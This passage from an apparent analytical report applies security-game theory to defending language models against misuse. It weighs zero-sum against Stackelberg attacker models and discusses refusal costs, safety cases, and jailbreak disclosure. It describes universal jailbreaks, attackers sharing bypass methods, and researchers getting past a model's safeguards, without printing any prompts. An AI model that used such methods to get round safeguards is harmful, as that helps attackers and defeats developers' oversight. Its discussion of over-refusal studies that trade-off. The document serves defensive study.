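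A zero-sum game can therefore give the right split even when the real game isn't zero-sum, as long as it uses the attacker's payoffs. In the monitoring example, a zero-sum game in which fraud is worth 3 and sabotage 2 gives the right split of 0.6 and 0.4. The zero-sum split in the table was wrong because it used the developer's losses, 1 and 10, as the attacker's gains. A training method makes a similar substitution if its judge scores how harmful a response is and the attacker's reward is the reverse of the defender's.

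Minimax odds minimize the attacker's best payoff without minimizing the developer's worst loss. The split of 0.6 and 0.4 holds the attacker to 1.2, the lowest any split can achieve, but exposes the developer to a loss of 6. The maximin strategy, a split of 1/11 and 10/11, limits the developer's loss to 0.91 but lets the profit-seeking attacker make about 2.7.

In this example, committing first changes what the attacker does but barely changes the developer's odds. If both sides choose at the same time, the developer still uses 0.6 and 0.4, and in equilibrium the attacker chooses sabotage one time in 11, so the average loss is 0.91. If the attacker can observe the odds, the developer can move a tiny amount of monitoring from fraud to sabotage. The attacker then always chooses fraud, and the loss falls to about 0.4. In a zero-sum game, observing the defender's odds would make no difference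 to either side.

Korzhyk and colleagues show that a defender's Stackelberg strategy is also a Nash strategy whenever its guards can cover any part of their usual round without covering the rest. This is reassuring for a defender that doesn't know whether attackers are watching. Air marshals don't meet the condition, because they have to fly whole tours that return to the starting point. However, in simulations with ten targets and a single attack, the two strategies conflicted in fewer than 6% of random games, even when guards had to follow fixed rounds.

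The result fails much more often when an attacker can hit several targets at once. In one of the paper's examples, a defender has one guard and three targets. The defender loses 10 if the first target is attacked while guarded and 11 if it is attacked while unguarded, so a guard there hardly reduces the damage. For each of the other two targets, the loss is 0 if guarded and 3 if not. The attacker makes two attacks and will avoid the first target if it can see that the guard spends two-thirds of the time there. The defender then loses an average of 5. If the attacker can't see how often the guard is there, guarding the first target doesn't deter the attacker. The defender's only Nash strategy leaves that target unguarded, the attacker always hits it, and the average loss is 12.5. This matters for AI misuse because a criminal can easily run several schemes at once.

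### When attackers want different things

Real attackers include people who want money and people who want to do harm, and a developer rarely knows which kind it faces. A Bayesian Stackelberg game describes this situation. The defender knows what share of attackers belongs to each type, but not the type of any particular attacker. It minimizes the average loss weighted by those shares, as in the earlier formula for expected harm. Here, however, each type of attacker sees the defender's odds and then chooses the target that best serves its goals.

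Suppose a share *q* of attackers in the monitoring example want to do harm and the rest want profit. With the Stackelberg split for profit-seekers, the defender loses 0.4(1 − *q*) + 6*q*. With the zero-sum split, the defender loses 0.91 for any *q*.

| Attackers who want to do harm | Loss with 0.6 on fraud | Loss with 1/11 on fraud |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.4 | 0.91 |
| 5% | 0.68 | 0.91 |
| 1 in 11 (about 9%) | 0.91 | 0.91 |
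| 20% | 1.52 | 0.91 |

The better of the two splits changes when harm-seekers exceed 1/11 of attackers. For any split between the two, profit-seekers commit fraud and harm-seekers commit sabotage. Moving some monitoring from sabotage to fraud then lowers the developer's loss by 1 for each profit-seeker and raises it by 10 for each harm-seeker, so it is worthwhile only if profit-seekers outnumber harm-seekers by more than ten to one. A compromise is never better than both splits, so a developer that is unsure whether harm-seekers make up 5% or 15% of attackers can't avoid the choice by picking a split in the middle. If it has to guess, the zero-sum split is safer, because wrongly choosing it adds much less loss than wrongly choosing the other.

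Evidence from banned accounts doesn't show the shares of the two types precisely enough to tell which side of such a threshold a developer is on. Large Bayesian games are also hard to solve. Korzhyk and colleagues wrote in 2011 that the known exact methods worked only for small games, because they had to list every possible way to assign the guards, and that list grows exponentially.

### When attackers make mistakes

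The Stackelberg split also relies on attackers always choosing the option with the highest payoff. At exactly 0.6 and 0.4, fraud and sabotage both have a payoff of 1.2, so a careless attacker might choose either. If half of the attackers chose sabotage, the developer would lose 3.2 on average, eight times the equilibrium loss.

Quantal response is a way to model people who usually choose well but sometimes make mistakes. The probability that an attacker chooses target *i* is

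exp(*λUᵢ*) / [exp(*λU*₁) + exp(*λU*₂) + … + exp(*λUₙ*)],

where *Uᵢ* is the attacker's average payoff from that target and *λ* measures how reliably the attacker picks the better option. If *λ* is 0, the attacker chooses at random. As *λ* grows, the attacker comes closer to always choosing the best option. Bad mistakes are rarer than slight ones, because the probability of choosing a target falls as its payoff falls.

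| *λ* | Best share of monitoring for fraud | Average loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.12 | 0.91 |
| 3 | 0.34 | 0.71 |
| 5 | 0.42 | 0.62 |
| No mistakes | 0.60 | 0.40 |

In these figures, which are for profit-seekers in the monitoring example, the developer's best split moves towards the zero-sum split as attackers become less reliable, because it takes a wider gap between the payoffs from fraud and sabotage to keep careless attackers away from sabotage. At *λ* = 1, the best split is very close to the one that assumes attackers want to do harm, although these attackers don't. A developer could therefore have good reason to use something like the zero-sum split even if its attackers' motives were nothing like those in the zero-sum model.

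*λ* is hard to find. *A Robust Approach to Addressing Human Adversaries in Security Games*, by Pita, John and colleagues, describes a method using quantal response as the leading way to allow for human attackers, based on experiments, and proposes a robust alternative. Experiments can show how people choose between targets in a laboratory game, but a spy or a professional fraudster may be far more careful than the average participant.

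### What the patrols have shown

Security games have been used in practice for longer than any training method for language models. Los Angeles airport has used a system called ARMOR since 2007 to decide where police set up checkpoints on the roads to its terminals and which terminals bomb-sniffing dogs patrol. The US Federal Air Marshals use a similar system, IRIS, to choose which flights to protect, because they can't protect them all.

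PROTECT schedules Coast Guard patrols in American ports at random, but sends them most often to valuable places such as important bridges and ferry terminals. Unlike the earlier systems, it models attackers with quantal response. According to The Maritime Executive's *USC Engineered AntiTerrorism System Deployed at Ports of Los Angeles*, patrols began using it in Boston in April 2011 and in New York in early 2012, and the Coast Guard then extended it to Los Angeles and Long Beach. Shieh, An and colleagues (2012) report in *PROTECT in the Ports of Boston, New York and Beyond* that the Coast Guard called PROTECT's use in Boston a success.

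A fourth system, PAWS, applies the same approach to poaching, with rangers as the defenders and wildlife as the target. *Artificial Intelligence for Social Good* (Shi, Wang and Fang, 2020), a survey of more than 1,000 papers, lists protecting wildlife from poachers among the field's successful projects.

These systems show that organisations can turn a security game into a schedule that people will follow for years, but they are much weaker evidence that the schedules prevent attacks. *A Framework for Evaluating Deployed Security Systems* (Taylor, Kiekintveld and colleagues, 2010) warns that computer scientists' usual tests, such as proving that a solution is optimal, may be largely irrelevant to whether a deployed system works. *Security Applications* (2009), an account of lessons from ARMOR and IRIS, notes that ideal controlled experiments are often impossible in the field and that laboratory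 experiments leave out some features of the real problem.

When attacks are rare, it is even harder to tell whether a defense works. Suppose an airport would suffer one attack every 50 years on average, and better patrols would halve that rate. The chance of ten years without an attack would be about 82% with the old patrols and 90% with the new ones, so ten quiet years would be almost no evidence of whether the new patrols worked. Poaching is far more common, so trials of PAWS could in principle provide more evidence, although rangers find only some of the traps, and they find more where they patrol more.

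Kim, Choo and colleagues (2026), in *Incentive-Aware AI Safety via Strategic Resource Allocation*, cite economists' cost-benefit studies to report that security games have saved the US government over $100 million. That figure doesn't measure how many attacks were prevented. Milind Tambe, a co-author of the paper, also helped to develop ARMOR and PROTECT and co-wrote much of the other research on these systems, including the work of Korzhyk, Shieh and Taylor. The reports may still be right, but there is little independent evidence. The deployments also can't show that the four payoffs for each target were accurate, because nobody asked the attackers about their payoffs.

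### Using security games for language models

Kim and colleagues suggest three uses for security games in AI safety:

- People who rate a model's responses for training might deliberately give misleading ratings. Corrupting 1–5% of the ratings can noticeably change a model's behaviour, so a developer could use a security game to decide which ratings to recheck.
- A company that tests a model before release could treat medicine, law and programming as targets, and divide its reviewers among them according to how much harm a failure would do.
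- A company with several models could decide which of them should handle which tasks, giving the most reliable ones to the tasks where a failure or an attack would be most serious.

These proposals come without experiments. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that the tasks people give a language model are open-ended, unlike an airport's fixed number of terminals, and that the payoffs are mostly unknown and can change quickly.

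Kim and colleagues also accept that outsiders will see only part of a developer's auditing policy. They treat full observation as a cautious assumption, arguing that a policy that works when some of it leaks will probably work in milder conditions too. This argument holds in zero-sum games but can fail in others. In the monitoring example, the developer loses 0.4 when attackers observe its odds and 0.91 in equilibrium when they don't, so full observation is the optimistic assumption. A developer that relied on the Stackelberg split would want attackers to know how often it watches for sabotage, and might publish the figure.

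Limited coverage also means something different for a language model. An automated filter can check every request, while airport guards can't check everything, but investigators' time and honest users' patience are still limited. Standard security games leave honest users out, because the payoffs depend only on which target the attacker chooses and whether a guard is there. Including honest users changes the advice. Suppose that monitoring sabotage full-time disrupted honest work, so that the defender lost 1 per attacker. The share of harm-seekers needed to justify the zero-sum split would then double, from 1/11 to 2/11.

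Researchers who apply Stackelberg games to language models don't always give attackers separate goals. Han and Zhu (2025), in *Toward a Dynamic Stackelberg Game-Theoretic Framework for Agentic AI Defense*, model a conversation in which the defender chooses a response first in each round, and the attacker replies after seeing it. A successful attack is worth +1 to the attacker and −1 to the defender, and every other outcome is worth 0 to both. The payoffs are therefore zero-sum, even though the defender moves first.

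Han and Zhu's defence searches for harmful prompts itself, records those that succeed, and blocks new prompts that are close to them in meaning. They tested it on DeepSeek-V3 with an automated attacker that sent 200 queries in each of five runs. The average number of successful attacks fell from 79.0 to 39.4. With 100 queries, it fell from 36.0 to 23.4 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and from 33.8 to 27.2 for Llama-3.1-70B. These are useful reductions, but many attacks still succeeded, and the tests did not include ordinary users. Han and Zhu infer from the small number of blocked prompts that the defence would do little damage to general usability. However, their payoffs don't penalise such damage. A blocked conversation and a helpful one are both worth 0, so a defender that blocked everything would get the best possible score.

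Other work on language models separates the two sides' goals. *Game Theory Meets LLM and Agentic AI* (2025) notes that attackers may want to disrupt a system, steal data or keep their access, while defenders want to limit damage and keep the system working. *LLM-Stackelberg Games* (Zhu, 2025) gives the sender and recipient of a deceptive email separate payoffs and makes the sender the leader, who moves first. Zhu questions the usual assumptions that players are fully rational and that the leader knows the follower's payoffs. The leader can instead guess how the follower will behave and correct that guess from the results.

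Zhu's order of moves is the reverse of an airport game's, but both orders can apply to the same product. A developer commits to its safeguards when it releases a model, but within a single exchange the attacker moves first, as Wen and colleagues assume in MAGIC.

### Making an attack not worth trying

*Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security* (Majumdar and Chavan, 2026) goes furthest in separating the attacker's gain, the cost of an attack and the defender's loss. The defender moves first, investing in finding weaknesses before attackers do and in repairing them quickly after an attack succeeds. The attacker sees this investment and decides how much effort *a* to put into looking for a weakness.

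The attacker finds the weakness at rate *ra*, where *r* is how productive each unit of effort is, and the defender finds it at rate *m*. If the attacker gets there first, they gain *v* per unit of time until the defender repairs the weakness, which takes 1/*μ* on average. Each unit of effort costs *k*. The attacker's expected profit is

(*v*/*μ*) × *ra*/(*ra* + *m*) − *ka*.

The first small amount of effort brings in *vr*/(*μm*) per unit and costs *k* per unit, and further effort brings in less. The attacker therefore gives up completely when

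*mμ* ≥ *vr*/*k*.

The defender can reach this threshold by finding weaknesses faster, repairing them faster or both. The defender's own loss determines only how much deterrence is worthwhile and doesn't appear in the condition.

Even when a defender can afford to deter every attack, it may be better off accepting some. In one of Majumdar and Chavan's examples, *m*, *μ*, *r* and *k* all start at 1, *v* is 4, and the defender loses 8 per unit of time after a successful attack. Without further investment, the attack succeeds half the time and the expected loss is 4. Suppose that raising *m* by 1 costs 1.5 and raising *μ* by 1 costs 2. Deterring the attacker then costs at least about 3.4. If the defender instead invests about 1.4, mostly in faster repair, the attack succeeds a third of the time, but the investment and expected loss together come to only about 3.0.

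Faster repair matters most when attacks are easy to mount. With the cost of effort cut to an eighth and different prices for the two kinds of investment, the best plan in the paper puts all extra spending into repair and none into finding weaknesses. The defender's total cost is then 4.10, compared with 6.57 if it can't invest in repair.

Majumdar and Chavan chose these numbers for illustration rather than estimating them from real attacks. Their formula also assumes that the attacker's gain grows with the time a weakness stays open. That fits a fraudster who needs an AI model's help every day, but not someone who needs only one dangerous answer. Fast repair would do little to deter the second attacker, who gains everything as soon as the answer arrives. Majumdar and Chavan's model also leaves out honest users, though they suggest adding limits on how far defences may disrupt ordinary tasks.

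### Three ways to model an attacker

Self-play, security economics and Stackelberg security games are useful for different questions, so a developer could use all three. In this table, "self-play" means Self-RedTeam, MAGIC and AdvGame, and "security economics" means mainly Herley's model.

| | Self-play training | Security economics | Stackelberg security games |
|---|---|---|---|
| Players | An attacker and a defender, played by one model or two | Many attackers and many possible victims | One defender and one attacker, who may belong to any of several types |
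| Payoffs | Main rewards are exact opposites in Self-RedTeam and MAGIC, but not in AdvGame | The attacker's profit, separate from the victim's loss | Four for each target, with zero-sum as a special case |
| Order of moves | The attacker writes a prompt and the defender responds, over many rounds | Attackers decide whether and whom to attack, given existing defences | The defender commits to its odds, then the attacker chooses a target |
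| Information | The defender sees the prompt but not the original request behind it | Attackers see only imperfect signs of who is worth attacking | The attacker knows the defender's odds, and the defender knows the attacker's payoffs or the share of each type |
| Costs | Attacks are free | An attack happens only if its expected gain exceeds its cost | Protection is limited, and the attacker's payoffs can include the cost of an attack |
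| Output | A trained model | The conditions under which an attack doesn't pay | A plan for dividing limited protection among targets |

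## When is the zero-sum model still the right choice?

The zero-sum model makes most sense when a developer knows little about what attackers want and a single success could be catastrophic. It also fits better when attackers copy each other's discoveries. It can be useful for training an AI model even if it describes real attackers badly. Each of these arguments has limits. A developer with partial knowledge of its attackers can also use models between the zero-sum model and a full description of the threat.

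### Planning without knowing what attackers want

A developer usually knows its own losses better than it knows attackers' goals, and its own losses are all it needs to find its maximin strategy. Let *u*(*d*, *a*) be the developer's payoff when it uses defence *d* and attackers do *a*. The developer chooses the defence whose worst payoff is highest. If that worst payoff is *v*, then

*u*(*d*, *a*) ≥ *v* for every *a*.

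This condition doesn't depend on the attacker's payoffs, so it holds for spies, fraudsters and vandals, even if they change or hide their motives. In the monitoring example, the zero-sum split limited the developer's loss to 0.91 whatever attackers wanted, while the developer could lose 6 with the split designed for profit-seekers.

But the guarantee covers only what the developer includes in *u*. If *u* includes only harmful answers, a developer can get the best possible guarantee by refusing everything. Real developers get some of their safety by refusing more requests, as Anthropic did when it tuned Fable 5's filters conservatively. In June 2026, after Amazon researchers got past the model's safeguards and used it to find software flaws, the US government imposed export controls, and Anthropic suspended the model for all users for almost three weeks. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026)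 describes a new filter that blocks the researchers' technique more than 99% of the time but also flags more harmless requests during ordinary coding.

Anthropic found that several weaker models, including GPT-5.5, could identify the same flaws, so an attacker would have gained little from the researchers' technique. By a worst-case standard, it was still a breach that had to be closed. If Anthropic's finding is right, honest programmers are being inconvenienced for a small reduction in risk. The burden on legitimate users can be adjusted, though. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* reports that the company has since revised its biology filter to block many fewer harmless requests than at launch, while keeping a safety margin.

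A developer can include refusals in *u*, and the guarantee then covers them. But the worst case might now be a day when the filter stops only honest people. A developer who plans for the worst case has to guard against both that day and a disaster, without considering how likely either is.

### When a few attackers could do most of the damage

Rare attackers can account for most of the expected harm if they could do enough damage, and a developer that minimizes expected harm would then design its defences mainly around them. If these attackers want to kill as many people as possible, they are close to the opponent in the zero-sum model, because they want what everyone else most wants to prevent and little would deter them.

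How well this argument applies to real models depends on who could carry out such an attack with a model's help. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) sets separate thresholds for two kinds of attacker. For known types of chemical and biological weapon, the threshold concerns people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree. For new types that could be at least as deadly as COVID-19, it concerns teams with millions of dollars and recent PhDs from leading programmes. Against the second group, the policy recommends stronger safeguards that even well-resourced attackers would be unlikely to get past reliably.

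This is worst-case planning against a limited class of attacker. Anthropic's test is also whether a model makes a catastrophe significantly more likely, so it takes into account what attackers could do without the model. A single failure need not be disastrous, either. In a 2025 report on its safeguards, Anthropic wrote that it expected people seeking such weapons to need dozens of answers over weeks or months, so it was most concerned about universal jailbreaks. In Liu and colleagues' theorem, by contrast, a single unsafe response gets the worst possible score.

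*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested how much language models help beginners in a real laboratory. The study gave 153 people with minimal laboratory experience eight weeks to attempt five tasks that together simulate making a virus from its genetic sequence. A randomly chosen 77 got access to leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the usual safety filters. The other 76 could use the internet but not language models.

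Only four people with AI (5.2%) and five without it (6.6%) completed the three core tasks. The AI group had higher success rates on four of the five tasks, but none of the differences was statistically significant when the researchers included everyone who had started the trial. AI users tended to get further before failing. Hong and colleagues pooled the results and estimated that AI multiplied the chance of success on a typical task by about 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model.

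These results suggest that a lack of practical skill held beginners back more than a lack of answers did. If that is still true, most of the expected harm from biological misuse comes from people who already have training. There are fewer of them, and they are probably better funded and more persistent than the average attacker, so the zero-sum model fits them better.

The trial is weak evidence that beginners are harmless, though. So few people finished that the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The models it used are now more than a year old, and Hong and colleagues warn against using their results to estimate the worst-case risk from the most advanced models. On the other hand, the participants had a fully equipped laboratory, and a real attacker would have to find one.

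Hacking doesn't require a laboratory, and more people can now do serious damage with it. Anthropic's September report on misuse describes a lone activist, several criminals and a state spy who each ran campaigns that would have needed many skilled people a year earlier. Most of the harm may therefore come from a large and varied group, which weakens the case for planning around a few determined attackers. It is also hard to say in advance which abilities are dangerous enough to justify planning for the worst. Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) notes that capabilities considered advanced today may later be routine for defenders.

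### When attackers copy each other

A varied group of attackers can behave like its most capable member if that member shares what they find. Suppose that 200 attackers each have a 1% chance of finding a way past a model's safeguards. If they keep their discoveries to themselves, two of them succeed on average. If they share everything, all 200 succeed whenever at least one of them does, which has a probability of

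1 − 0.99²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.87.

The average number who succeed rises from 2 to about 173. A developer that tested its safeguards against a typical attacker would badly underestimate the danger.

Attackers do share methods. In November 2025, Anthropic described how a suspected state-sponsored group had organized largely automated attacks. By September 2026, Anthropic had seen the same approach among every class of attacker it investigated, and free public tools reproduced much of it. FAR.AI tested Grok 4.5 and estimated that an attacker could find a universal jailbreak for every kind of harm in the test by spending $58. According to *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, some successful jailbreaks combined techniques that anyone could find online in about 15 minutes. *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026) cites reports that the terrorist group Boko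 Haram trains its members to get past safeguards.

Developers have begun to take copying into account when they grade jailbreaks. A draft scale that Anthropic proposed for jailbreaks used in hacking measures how easy a jailbreak is to obtain, as well as its breadth and ease of use. A jailbreak that is already public gets the full score for availability, and one that a trusted researcher keeps confidential gets none. But a jailbreak that gives attackers nothing beyond their existing tools gets the lowest overall rating, however widely it has spread.

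Copying also makes a jailbreak easier for the developer to discover and fix. Suppose a shared jailbreak reaches 20 new attackers a day and the developer blocks it after three days. By then 60 of the 200 attackers have it. All 60 could succeed if their crime takes one day of help from the model, but if it takes three weeks, none can finish unless they find another method.

*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* applies this reasoning to a simulated product. After a universal jailbreak appears, the risk takes about three months to exceed the developer's limit, so a response within a month is soon enough. The figures are illustrative, but they show why how quickly a developer fixes a jailbreak can matter more than whether one exists. Wang and colleagues add that developers can often patch single-message attacks quickly, while longer conversations give attackers more ways to adapt.

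Developers may be slow to hear about a jailbreak. Barton-Cooper and Gleave write that companies can usually fix a jailbreak once they know about it, but that only OpenAI and Anthropic offer a concrete way to report one. Barton-Cooper reported a universal jailbreak to xAI in October 2025 and received only an automated response. OpenAI and Anthropic also require confidentiality agreements for some of their programmes, which may prevent researchers from warning other companies whose models have the same weakness. Some researchers publish their findings on social media instead, where attackers can read them before anyone has fixed the problem.

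Account bans slow copying because each attacker has to risk an account to use the shared method. But attackers can use other people's accounts. One criminal in Anthropic's September report spent roughly three weeks attacking other organizations with an AI key stolen from a victim. Neither bans nor patches help once someone has downloaded an open-weight model. The zero-sum model is therefore most accurate for attacks that spread faster than developers can respond, and for AI models that developers can no longer control.

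### Using a false description to train a model

Training against an opponent that tries to cause every kind of failure can be useful even if no real attacker has that goal. The opponent may find weaknesses that a more realistic one would miss, and its designer doesn't have to guess what real attackers want. In Self-RedTeam and MAGIC, self-play made several models more resistant to harmful requests, though those gains may not carry over to public use.

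A lower attack success rate on a benchmark shows that a model resists the benchmark's prompts more often, as scored by the benchmark's judge. The share of real attacks that succeed may not fall as much, because real attackers can try again. Suppose training halves the success rate of a single attempt, from 40% to 20%. If an attacker makes ten independent attempts, their chance of succeeding at least once falls only from 99% to 89%.

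Testers can also miss attacks that others find. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for GPT-5.6 Sol, but Barton-Cooper and Gleave report that one exists and that it got the model to help with cyberattacks. Wang and colleagues cite a survey of more than 200 safety evaluations, most of which tested only the model and not how people would use it.

Benchmarks can also make a model look more dangerous than it is. Tests that use automated attacks often allow unlimited attempts, while a company can ban a real user who keeps trying. Knowledge benchmarks can overstate the danger too. The models in the laboratory trial belonged to a generation that outperformed experts on some biology tests, but beginners who used them were no more likely to complete the core tasks.

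A developer can therefore train with zero-sum rewards without believing that they describe the threat. It then has to test how well the finished product, with its filters and account bans in place, performs against people who adapt to those defenses, and measure how often it refuses honest users.

### Between a best guess and the worst case

Three kinds of model let a developer use partial knowledge of its attackers, so it doesn't have to assume either that it knows them exactly or that it knows nothing about them.

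With interval payoffs, the developer knows only a range for the attacker's gain from each target, and chooses the defence whose worst case within those ranges is best. In the monitoring example, if unmonitored sabotage could be worth up to 3 to the attacker, the best choice is to watch for fraud half the time. As that upper limit rises, the developer should spend more time watching for sabotage. If it reaches 30, the best choice is the zero-sum split.

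The regret of a defence is its loss minus the smallest loss the developer could have had if it had known who the attackers were. Under **minimax regret**, the developer chooses the defence whose largest possible regret is smallest.

**Robust mixes.** The developer lists the mixes of attacker types that it considers plausible, and minimizes its expected loss under the worst mix on the list. If *P* is the set of plausible mixes, it chooses *d* to minimize

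max over *p* in *P* of [*p*₁*L*₁(*d*) + *p*₂*L*₂(*d*) + … + *pₙLₙ*(*d*)],

where the expression in brackets is the earlier formula for expected harm per attacker.

Suppose a developer must choose one of three filters for a new product. Some attackers are casual and give up easily, and the rest are determined. The invented losses in this table include the harm from attacks and the harm from refusing honest users. The strict filter stops every attack, so its loss of 14 comes entirely from refusals.

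| Filter | Loss if all attackers are casual | Loss if all are determined | Largest regret | Worst loss if 5–20% are determined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light | 2 | 30 | 16 | 7.6 |
| Medium | 5 | 16 | 3 | 7.2 |
| Strict | 14 | 14 | 12 | 14 |

For example, if all attackers are casual, the strict filter loses 14 when the light one would have lost 2, a regret of 12.

A developer that plans for the worst case chooses the strict filter, because its loss with that filter never exceeds 14. One that guesses 10% of attackers are determined chooses the light filter, which has an expected loss of 4.8. A developer that uses minimax regret chooses the medium filter, as does one that uses the robust approach if the share of determined attackers could be from 5% to 20%. The strict filter has the lowest expected loss only if more than about 82% of attackers are determined, so a developer that chooses it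 is either very pessimistic or unwilling to rely on any estimate.

The robust approach depends on an accurate range. If the upper limit were 15% instead of 20%, the light filter would be best. If the developer couldn't rule out any mix, it would have to prepare for a population made up entirely of determined attackers, and would choose the strict filter again. Minimax regret doesn't need a range, but its ranking of two defences can depend on which other defences the developer considered. Like worst-case planning, it also ignores how likely each kind of attacker is.

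For most misuse, a robust mix seems the most sensible starting point, because developers have some evidence about who attacks them but can't precisely estimate the share of each type of attacker. For catastrophic misuse, they have so few cases that the plausible range of shares may be too wide to help much.

### What official guidance tells developers to assume

The UK's official guidance lets developers choose which attackers to prepare for, and does not tell them to use the zero-sum model. The AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* recommends five steps, in which a developer states what its safeguards must prevent, describes the safeguards, gathers evidence that they work, plans regular reassessments, and decides whether the evidence and the plan are sufficient. In the first step, the institute considers it valuable to name the attackers the developer has in mind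 and any assumptions about them. Two companies could therefore follow the same steps and prepare for very different attackers.

The institute also helped to write *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, which makes more specific assumptions. Its attacker is a novice with less than $30,000 who spends more than two weeks trying to cause large-scale harm. Novices differ in how long they will persist. The yearly risk is

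*R* = *aD* ∫ *p*(*t*)*f*(*t*) d*t*,

where *a* is the expected number of attempts a year, *D* is the average damage from a success, *p*(*t*) is the chance of success after spending time *t*, and *f*(*t*) describes how long novices are willing to spend.

Safeguards reduce the risk by making each attempt take longer. If a project would take 30 days with an unrestricted model, and getting past the safeguards adds 20 days, anyone who would give up before day 50 fails. The developer compares the resulting risk with the risk if it had never released the model.

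The safety case is more cautious about skill. The people who test the safeguards should be more competent on average than the novices, have at least the same resources, and earn large sums for succeeding. The developer therefore tests against strong attackers but estimates harm from a realistic population. This is close to the robust approach, since it uses the available evidence about attackers and makes pessimistic assumptions where there is none. The safety case also warns that too much pessimism could lead to false alarms and burden companies unnecessarily. The AI Security Institute's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* adds that developers may need to keep revising their assumptions about attackers after release.

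The example safety case sets a limit on risk but not on refusals, so a developer could meet it with a model that turned away many honest users. GovAI's *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse* recommends that companies report how often their safeguards block harmless prompts, which would make this problem visible. It also outlines a way to judge safeguards separately against different kinds of attacker.

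The zero-sum model assumes that one unsafe response could be catastrophic, which is closest to the truth for harms that need only a few answers from the model. A ban or a patch would come too late to prevent these harms, so the developer has to rely on the model and its filters getting every answer right. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* leaves open what to do about them. Its safety case works best when an attacker needs the model's help for weeks, which gives the developer time to notice and respond.
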